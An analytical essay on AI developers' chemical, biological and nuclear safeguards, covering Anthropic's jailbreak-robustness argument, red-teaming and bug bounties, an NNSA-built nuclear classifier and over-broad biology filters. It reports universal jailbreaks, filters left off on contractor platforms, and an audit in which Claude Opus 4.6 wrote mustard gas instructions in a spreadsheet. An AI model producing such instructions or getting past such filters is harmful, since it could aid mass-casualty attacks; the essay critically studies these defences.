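No test result by itself shows that a model is safe to release, so the developer has to argue that it is. Anthropic had to do this in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. Its policy then required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company thought its safeguards met this standard.

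Anthropic begins the report by interpreting "robust" as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejects a reading that would require the safeguards to work every time. That is a reasonable standard for a business and probably the only one anyone could have met. However, Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

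Anthropic argues that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that getting them would take a universal jailbreak that doesn't reduce the quality of the answers. It also argues that such jailbreaks are hard to find, and that it will notice when one becomes public and repair the filter. It concluded that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

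Several kinds of evidence suggest that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. The four people who beat the public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Before release, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions in many known ways, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of the resulting 10,000 attempts. The classifiers also blocked every question from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public tests of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not aimed to block every question in the public tests, because the test writers had left out the most dangerous material.

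To test whether a classifier could be repaired quickly, Anthropic divided its old red-teaming data by date. It trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier attacks and tested it on the later ones. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though checking and installing it could take days. The new classifier also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

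The report also describes a trial of how much a successful jailbreak helps the user. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a working jailbreak built into a tool. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, and both did significantly worse than the group with the unprotected model. The groups were very small, and the trial covered only one jailbreak, which Anthropic says may not be typical. Cunningham and colleagues later measured how much two other jailbreaks reduced a model's performance. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, so some jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers much less than others.

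The argument's weakest point is its assumption about time. Getting answers on one day in five to ten is little use to a novice who discovers a new problem every week, but it is much more useful to someone who already knows what to ask, since dozens of questions fit into a single day. Anthropic concedes that a person might get a full plan in a short period and carry it out without further help, and says it has less assurance against this. Mostly through reasoning rather than measurement, it judges other routes unlikely, such as buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's access, stealing the model or assembling an answer from harmless-looking questions.

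In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. But the ones it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. It had also put less emphasis on searching past conversations for signs of jailbreaks, because the results had not been "actionable enough". In the original report, the company had expected this search to be one way of noticing a jailbreak in use.

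The argument also assumed that the filters were switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged messages, so nobody could see the gap in the logs. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. Thousands of hours of red teaming had not revealed this gap because the red teamers were attacking the filter on systems where it was running.

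### The patient adversary

One successful attack by red teamers proves that a filter can be broken, but a failed attempt shows only that those people didn't break it with the time and money they had. Red teamers spent 1,736 hours on the January 2026 system, about what one person works in a year. A government programme with ten specialists would put in as many hours in little more than a month. Dozens of independent red teamers probably try more ideas than one person would in the same number of hours, but the test was still small compared with the effort a state could make.

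Money also motivates researchers and attackers differently. Anthropic runs a permanent bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It has raised the top reward from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000, and reported in February 2026 that more than 100 people took part each month. If a good jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, the original maximum came to $520 an hour. This is a fair offer to a hobbyist or security researcher who might otherwise post the jailbreak online. It does nothing to attract reports from people who want to use what they find, and they have every reason to keep quiet so that Anthropic doesn't fix the weakness.

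Sharma and colleagues offer a calculation that seems to favour the defender. They imagine a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unprotected model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the filter, even their best red teamer would get full answers for only 60% of the steps and partial answers for the rest. A step with a partial answer succeeds half the time, so the average chance per step drops to 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 1 in 13 to about 2 in a million.

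The result depends on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each step. The researchers note that people can often recover from a mistake by asking again, and they call the model illustrative. An attacker who can tell that a step has failed, and has months to repeat it, would lose time, but the model treats the whole project as failed. A novice may not be able to tell that a step has failed, so the calculation describes novices better than scientists.

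The test questions have a similar problem. Red teamers get a fixed list of eight or ten plainly harmful questions that can be graded automatically. Anthropic's 2026 biology filter has to stop sophisticated actors, who the company expects will keep to the language of ordinary research. A specialist who does this might never ask a question on such a list. A bounty for answers to the listed questions therefore can't measure how often the filter misses harmful questions that nobody thought to include.

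Better testers help to some extent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British government institutes that test AI systems. Their red teamers found a universal jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw. In its plans for 2027, Anthropic says it may need to stop people more sophisticated than its present red teaming and bounty can simulate, and it wants a world-class team of its own. The key knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year before the two began to develop safeguards together.

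## The nuclear classifier built with the US government

The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. It couldn't tell Anthropic most of what its staff know about building a bomb, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they built a classifier using material that each could share with the other.

US secrecy law is unusually strict about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", which means it is classified from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes how Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to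 distribute. Similarly, a company that tested its model by asking for a bomb design might create classified information on its own computers, so thorough red teaming has to take place somewhere equipped to handle such information.

### A list the government could share

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot planned to last until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Testers in such an environment can ask what a weapon designer would ask and compare the answers with what they know. When Anthropic described the project in August 2025, it didn't say whether Claude had revealed anything sensitive.

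After a year of this, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which Anthropic describes as signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read and build on it. They used it to build a classifier, so the list served much the same purpose as the written "constitution" behind the company's other filters.

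The partners then checked the classifier using synthetic prompts instead of real conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. This process let the NNSA assess the classifier without seeing users' conversations or telling Anthropic the secrets behind the labels.

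The list contains only what the NNSA was willing to release, so the classifier may be weakest on the most sensitive points, where even naming the sign would reveal something. The agency could partly make up for this by marking results as wrong without giving a reason, but each correction also reveals information, so there is presumably a limit to how many it could give. Outsiders can't judge how serious the gap is because the list isn't public, and publishing it would show a would-be bomb maker what to avoid.

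### What the August 2025 test measured

In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and produced no false positives. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of harmful and benign prompts, but the percentages give it away. Since there were no false positives, every error was a miss. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts. If *h* is the harmful share of the test, then

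0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts in total, the results would look roughly like this:

| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign | 0 | 81 | 81 |

About 80 benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the true false-positive rate were *p*, the chance of no errors on 80 benign prompts would be (1 − *p*)^80. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, so at 95% confidence, zero errors is compatible with any false-positive rate up to that figure. To show with the same confidence that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand harmless nuclear conversations, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without an error. The miss rate is uncertain too, since 11 misses in 219 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 9%.

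The 96.2% accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 27% on this test but more than 99% on real traffic, where almost every nuclear conversation is harmless.

These calculations also depend on the test prompts being a fair sample of what people ask, which they weren't. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations often fall into grey areas. It doesn't say whether it measured the final figures on fresh prompts or on ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the results would overstate the classifier's performance.

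Some press coverage misreported the classifier's test results or its purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected this to harmful conversations labelled benign. The original version would have meant that the classifier wrongly flagged about one in twenty people with innocent nuclear questions. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said the classifier could "block" concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Anthropic described it as a monitoring tool, and it is not supposed to flag reactor questions.

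### On real conversations

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It didn't publish the percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. If the classifier screened a random tenth of all conversations, it would catch fewer than one in ten of the weapons queries. But someone planning a weapon would probably come back many times. After 30 such conversations, the chance that at least one had been flagged would be about 95%, assuming each was equally likely to be flagged. Screening at that level could eventually find a persistent user, but it couldn't be relied on to stop a particular answer.

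The classifier soon produced false positives on real traffic, which it had not done in the test. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected the mistakes with "hierarchical summarization", a step that reviews several flagged conversations together. One user asking how quickly a country could build a bomb may look suspicious, but when hundreds of people ask the same thing in the week of an air strike, they are obviously responding to the news.

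Group review suits a monitor better than a filter because a filter can't wait for hundreds of similar conversations before deciding whether to block one. Anthropic doesn't discuss the risk that a summary could correctly explain most of a group as interest in the news but hide one conversation that had a different purpose. Without figures on how many flags the review dismissed and how many of those a person checked, it's hard to know how much safety Anthropic gave up to reduce false alarms.

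The classifier's one reported success was flagging deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know about the classifier. The result has some value as a blind test, because the testers couldn't have tailored their prompts to the tool. But a careful specialist would try to avoid raising alarm. Anthropic reported no case of a real user trying to develop a nuclear weapon. That may mean that nobody tried, that the classifier missed the attempts, or that the company chose not to mention them.

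### How much an assistant could add

The classifier is useful only if an AI assistant could help someone get a nuclear weapon, and many specialists doubt that one could help much. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Bajema and Zarka interviewed and surveyed experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then held a workshop on how AI might affect each stage of a weapons programme over the next five to ten years.

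Bajema and Zarka summed up the nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI can help with simulations and component design, make manufacturing more efficient and help a state source parts covertly. It can't produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, which takes large facilities, a lot of money and years of work that is difficult to hide. They conclude that AI doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Many of the experts they interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't use the answers.

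If a student could produce a plausible design from public information in 1976, as Phillips did, then basic design knowledge has not been the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon for half a century. Amazon's trial of attack planning also found no material uplift in its nuclear smuggling exercise. But the Phillips case gives some support to the people who want screening too, because the government thought his design dangerous enough to classify even though he used nothing secret. An assistant that combines public sources well could help far more people do the same, and faster.

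The expert study collected opinions, mostly from people who advise governments, and did not test any model. Bajema and Zarka warn that their assessment could change quickly if models master the underlying science or direct robots that can do hands-on work. Their argument about practical skill may therefore become outdated, but their argument about fissile material should hold for longer because a better chatbot still can't enrich uranium.

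If they are right, the people who would gain most from an assistant are engineers in a state programme that already has the material or can make it. Like trained biologists, they could ask in ordinary technical language that contains none of the signs on the NNSA's list, so the classifier would be best at spotting novices, who are the least able to build a bomb.

Anthropic argues for the classifier on the grounds that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. Even a small chance of contributing to a nuclear weapon can justify a safeguard that burdens users little, and a monitor barely affects innocent users as long as someone reviews each flag before acting on it. The argument would be much weaker for a filter that blocked most nuclear questions, as Anthropic's biology filter did with biology questions when Fable 5 came out. Such a filter would hinder engineers and students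 every day, while the difficulty of obtaining fissile material would still be the main obstacle to building a bomb.

### Other companies and later models

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether any have. The technical work may well be easy, but Anthropic described the project as a blueprint for developers to follow "in partnership with NNSA", so another company would also need the agency's time and trust.

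Anthropic's access to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) became uncertain in early 2026. During a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

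The order was about what the government uses, and the classifier runs on Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could presumably keep it running whatever the outcome of the review. Updating it would be harder, because new models may give new kinds of help, and only people with access to the secrets can judge which of them are dangerous. Anthropic can generate new prompts itself, but without the NNSA it can't be sure that the labels are right.

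Nuclear risk has become less prominent in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. OpenAI tested its o1 model in late 2024 by having nine radiological and nuclear specialists question a version without safety training. It also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and nonproliferation, and another 87 that called for expert and tacit knowledge. On the first set, the released version did 20% better than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, assesses severe risks in three categories, none of them nuclear: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

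Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only chemical and biological weapons evaluations. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company's August 2026 Risk Report has one threat model for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for automated research. The automated research model could cover nuclear weapons, since the September card names weapons development as a field in which such research might threaten international security. But that scenario involves AI that replaces or greatly speeds up large teams of top researchers, not a chatbot that helps one person.

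The companies may be putting their effort where they expect the most harm. Anthropic says it focused on biological weapons at first because the consequences could be so severe, and the experts' view of fissile material also supports this explanation. Testing for nuclear risks may also be continuing in secret, where the most informative results would have to stay anyway. Readers can't tell from the cards which explanation is right. Either way, the change leaves the public with less evidence about nuclear risk as the models become more capable.

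Some specialists want cooperation between companies and governments to depend less on individual deals. In April 2026, more than 100 experts from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons. After the meeting, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* for a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They write that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons experts are needed to judge when it becomes a concrete danger. The NNSA and Anthropic divided the work in much the same way, but only for nuclear weapons and Anthropic's models. A forum with many members would be less vulnerable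 to a dispute between one company and one president, but it would find secrets harder to handle because few members could see the same classified material.

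## Where the line falls in chemistry

The NNSA had to write a special list for Anthropic because most real signs of nuclear weapons work are secret. For chemistry, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already has public annexes, called schedules, that list the chemicals governments watch most closely. But whether a chemical counts as a weapon doesn't depend on its being on a schedule.

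### Purpose in the treaty, names in the filter

Article II of the Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A chemical is toxic if its action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin. Chlorine is toxic in this sense, so a cylinder that a waterworks can lawfully buy to disinfect drinking water is a chemical weapon if someone buys it to use against people.

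This definition also covers new molecules. If a chemist makes one for the first time and means to poison people with it, it is banned at once.

Chemicals must be held for a permitted purpose, and their types and quantities must fit that purpose. An inspector can therefore question a company that says it makes pesticide but holds ten times the ingredients it could use. A filter on an AI assistant rarely has this kind of evidence, because users don't include stock records with their questions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, also warns that people could make chemical weapons in small laboratories or even at home, where there may be no records.

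The schedules help governments decide where to look. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, the scheduled chemicals were chosen for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial utility. Chlorine, the first lethal gas that armies used on a large scale, is not on any of the schedules. Governments never relied on the schedules alone, and the treaty's inspections also cover some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

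A list makes a filter easier to build, because engineers can generate training examples for every name on it and two reviewers will nearly always agree whether a substance is listed. This helps explain why the chemical rules Anthropic published in 2025 forbade help with making Schedule 1 substances regardless of purpose. But a filter based only on the schedules would miss chlorine and any newly invented agent. It could also flag legitimate work. Nitrogen mustards are on Schedule 1, and doctors have treated cancer with one of them since the 1940s, so a hospital pharmacist may have good reason to ask about a listed warfare agent. Schedule 1 also includes two natural toxins, which brings some biologists' toxin research under the chemical treaty.

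### Forty thousand candidates

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, showed how far chemistry could extend beyond any list. It describes an experiment with a commercial model that proposed possible medicines. Such a model normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic. The researchers changed it to favour them instead, and within hours it had proposed some 40,000. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, notes that some were related to known chemical warfare agents. Urbina and colleagues published the result to warn others in drug discovery, a field that had given little thought to misuse.

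One view is that the experiment helped with only the easiest part of making a chemical weapon. It took place entirely on a computer, and the toxicity of the candidates was a prediction. Someone who wanted to use one would have to find a way to make it, get the ingredients, survive the work, and end up with something stable enough to store and release. An attacker also has little need for 40,000 new poisons, because existing ones are deadly enough.

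The objection is right that making a weapon is difficult, but a new molecule still gives an attacker an advantage because it isn't on anyone's list. The gap between design and production may also shrink. The OPCW describes software that plans how to make a molecule, and "cloud laboratories" where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. Together, these could in principle let someone design and make a complex molecule without handling the ingredients. Authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of what was happening.

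A chatbot filter would not have stopped the 2022 experiment, because the researchers used a specialised program and didn't need an AI assistant. The safeguard would have to be in the program or in the laboratory that takes the order.

### Instructions in a spreadsheet

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a gap in Claude's training to refuse weapons work in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6. The card describes an automated audit in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and tries to draw harmful behaviour out of another. The main audit ran about 2,400 investigations on each model. In a small, separate pilot, the auditor could also let the model use an isolated computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, and put its own files there for the model to find.

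In one of these tests, Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for producing mustard gas. In another, it worked on the accounts of a group strongly implied to be a criminal gang. The older Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Some of this behaviour was absent or much rarer when the auditor and the model only exchanged text. Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective when a model operates a computer.

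Anthropic wrote in its summary of the findings that the models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". This is a mild description of detailed instructions for making a Schedule 1 chemical. It could be fair if the instructions were wrong or added nothing to what is already in print, but the account of the pilot doesn't cover whether a chemist checked them. It also doesn't give the number of tests or failures, so the finding shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

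Anthropic tested the model without external safeguards such as classifiers, which might have stopped the instructions from reaching a real user. To stop them, a classifier would have to read what the model types into other programs as well as what it writes in the chat.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reported the finding alongside Anthropic's view that the risk was low but not negligible. Axios noted that the risk assessment was largely about harmful actions that models take without malicious direction from a person, so the rating doesn't measure how likely someone is to make a chemical weapon with Claude's help.

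The headline results in later system cards are more general. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and their *System Card* (Anthropic, June 2026) placed Mythos 5 between two recent models on computer-use safety tests. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties. These results are reassuring about the models as a whole, but a broad score can hide a rare, serious failure. In Anthropic's example, a model that provides detailed chemical weapons guidance a quarter of the time might score about the same as one that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party.

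### What chemists could do with Mythos 5

Anthropic ran no chemical weapons evaluations in-house when it released Opus 4.6. It gave priority to biology, relied on partners to assess chemistry, and monitored use of the model for chemical risks. By June it had tested chemistry more directly, using a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards.

Expert red teamers rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, and Anthropic says their ratings were higher than the median in biology. The company also ran a trial on novel chemical agents, in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. It calls the participants non-experts, presumably because weapons were not their field. The model group's uplift clustered around "moderate", and Anthropic describes its advantage over the internet-only group as significant. The size of that advantage is very uncertain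 because the comparison group had only three people.

The plans from the trial looked plausible on paper. They used unscheduled agents and ordinary commercial chemicals, so a filter based only on the schedules would have missed much of what mattered. But they relied on untested physics and ran into problems of scale that the model couldn't solve.

The model made arithmetic mistakes, couldn't reliably write molecular structures in standard notation, and gave invented figures with the same confidence as figures it had looked up. The only way to tell the two kinds of figures apart was to work them out again, which a trained chemist can do but a novice probably can't. Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model, so trained users pose the same problem in chemistry as in biology and nuclear work.

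### What the filters block

Anthropic says all its recent frontier models have had classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological use. It is hard to tell how much chemistry these covered in practice. In February, the only chemical safeguard the company mentioned was monitoring, and in its launch post for Fable 5, it said it had long blocked "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries".

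The filter that came with Fable 5 in June 2026 was much broader. It sent most questions related to biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, whether or not they looked harmful. In Anthropic's own apps, users got an answer from Opus and a notice of the switch. Businesses that connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

Anthropic justified this part of the filter almost entirely with biology. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous biological research, and its main example was a test involving the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. In the launch post, Anthropic gave no separate reason for including chemistry, although the red teamers' high ratings would have been a good one.

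Toxicologists probably lose the most from a filter like this, because they study how substances harm the body and at what dose. Some ChatGPT users have already lost their accounts over questions about poisons. Many insecticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a pesticide chemist who wants to make a product safer for farm workers has to ask how strongly it affects people. Drug chemists routinely test their candidates for toxicity, and may describe a molecule's worst properties in detail because they want to get rid of them.

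At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but that figure is little evidence of how often chemists encountered one. If one session in a hundred was about chemistry, all of them could have fallen back and the overall figure could still have been above 95%. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash, but attributed it to AI researchers, who were especially angry that some downgrades would be invisible. Anthropic then agreed to notify users.

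A fallback does less damage than a refusal because Opus 4.8 can still explain how an insecticide works or help write a safety sheet. A chemist loses most on difficult research problems, where Fable 5 has the biggest advantage. The filter may also have become less disruptive since then, but the 85% fall Anthropic reported after its August revision was in biology fallbacks and can't simply be applied to chemistry.

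Verified access could help some of these people. At launch, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards together for a small number of researchers at life science organisations. A drug chemist at a biotechnology company might well qualify, but it is less clear that a toxicologist at a pesticide manufacturer would, even though the filter interferes with the work of both.

### What the OPCW recommends

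The OPCW deals with governments and can't order an AI company to change its filter. It can advise, and it has paid much more attention to AI since it held a conference on the subject with Morocco in October 2024. An OPCW (2025) note on the conference stressed the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and called for all regions to share in the benefits. At a 2025 meeting of the OPCW's scientific advisers, the Director-General described AI as a priority but asked the advisers to keep a broad perspective (OPCW, 2025). The 15-member working group on AI met throughout that year and published its report in March 2026.

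The OPCW group was concerned about companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis, some of which may not check who their customers are. It suggested that these companies verify a user's identity and, where appropriate, employer and purpose before granting access to advanced features. It also suggested filters that block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It formally recommended only that the OPCW keep a list of these vendors, make them aware of the risks and encourage them to act. Until the vendors act, a user whom Claude turns away may find a more specialised tool with fewer checks.

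The group also wants a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse of AI. Its first suggestions include unusual patterns of questions on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive queries, rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates, and the acquisition of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The prototyping could be ordinary work at a drug company, and the last indicator again raises the problem of purpose, since someone has to decide what context is legitimate. The indicators would be more useful in combination, but AI providers don't normally see chemical orders, and chemical suppliers don't normally see the questions people ask an AI.

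Blocking by subject can't be enough on its own, as the OPCW's own plans show. The working group recommends that the organisation explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals related to known warfare agents and identifying new ways someone might make them, including from chemicals that aren't controlled. The aim is to prepare for future threats, which the general purpose criterion allows. Yet it would be reasonable for a filter that can't tell who is asking to block the same questions.

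## Claude Fable 5's biology filter and verified access for scientists

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a filter that barely distinguished harmless biology questions from dangerous ones. It sent even students' homework questions to a weaker model. In August the company began to let everyday biology questions through again. Scientists who want broader access must now verify their identity.

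### Falling back instead of refusing

The fallback model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Having a fallback at all changes how much it makes sense to block. Suppose *p* is the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the damage if the strong model answers a harmful one, and *C* the cost of withholding its answer from an honest user. Blocking is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

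If a miss did 100,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. A fallback inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, so *C*, the damage from a wrongful block, is smaller and the provider can justify blocking more. Nobody can put a real number on *H*, the damage from a miss, but the formula shows why a company that fears a catastrophe might block requests it thinks are almost certainly innocent.

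The drawback is that a person with bad intentions also gets an answer. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help such a person as much as Fable 5 could, so the arrangement depends on the fallback model staying less able to help with weapons work. Each new Opus model makes the fallback more useful to biologists, but also a weaker barrier to misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein design test when it ran without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which the company had reserved for vetted users in September, scored 79.1%. The cheaper class of model had therefore caught up with the restricted one on this test within a few months, although protein design is only one skill and ordinary users get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on.

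### Why the margin was so wide

Besides its worry about well-resourced groups, Anthropic justified the broad filter by pointing to its models' growing skill at real scientific work. Its main example was a gene therapy test in which Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

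That is good evidence of skill in biology but only indirect evidence of danger. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The company was extrapolating from a useful, fairly easy task to harder, harmful ones, and a broad filter gave it time to check whether the extrapolation was right.

In August, Anthropic added a reason to worry about well-resourced groups, citing the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A filter designed to stop novices would do little against a state's scientists. But those scientists could use another company's model, so blocking them on Fable 5 helps only while it can do things they can't get elsewhere, as Anthropic believes it can.

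As a safety margin, the filter also blocks some requests that are very likely benign, because its scores can be imprecise. If a dual-use request looks slightly more innocent than it is, a filter with a wide margin still catches it.

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Most customers, such as programmers and accountants, hardly noticed the filter. Fewer than 5% of sessions at launch involved any fallback, including fallbacks for cybersecurity and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. Since the filter caught most biology requests, biology can't have come up in much more than 5% of sessions.

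### What drug developers missed

The launch announcement also said that Anthropic's protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold and had found strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. A biotechnology company that bought access to Fable 5 and tried the same work would mostly have got answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the policy on social media. "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," he wrote, in a post that pharmaphorum quoted. In his next line, on Alzheimer's disease, he described the model becoming "a bit dumb" at the AI part of the work. He therefore seems to have been criticizing limits on AI research at least as much as the biology filter.

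His post shows that the policy angered people, but not how often the filter blocked honest biologists. Anthropic didn't give that rate in either of its announcements. The rate was presumably close to 100% at launch, since the company set out to block nearly all of biology. Even its much narrower 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged about a fifth of the advanced biology questions in one of its own tests.

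Anthropic conceded the researchers' main point in August, writing that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The restriction applied even to scientists the company was subsidising. Winners of its rare disease research grants could spend their credits on Opus or other models approved for biology, and Anthropic said projects likely to trigger the classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Later that month, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but limited those working in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models.

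### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks revising the filter and announced the result on August 7. The team first rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing the benign uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then wrote new training data to match the new rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, the team checked that the classifier still flagged harmful content and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through.

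Most of the improvement probably came from the detailed description of benign uses. A classifier can't learn to pass a question about a blood test if its rules treat all of biology alike. After the revision, Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about symptoms or lab results or studied biology, and said health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

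These categories overlap. A doctor treating a farm worker for insecticide poisoning has a question about both clinical care and toxicology. A teacher preparing a lesson on how viruses enter cells is doing both education and virology. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement which category takes priority, so the answer may depend on how the doctor or teacher words the question.

### What the 85% leaves out

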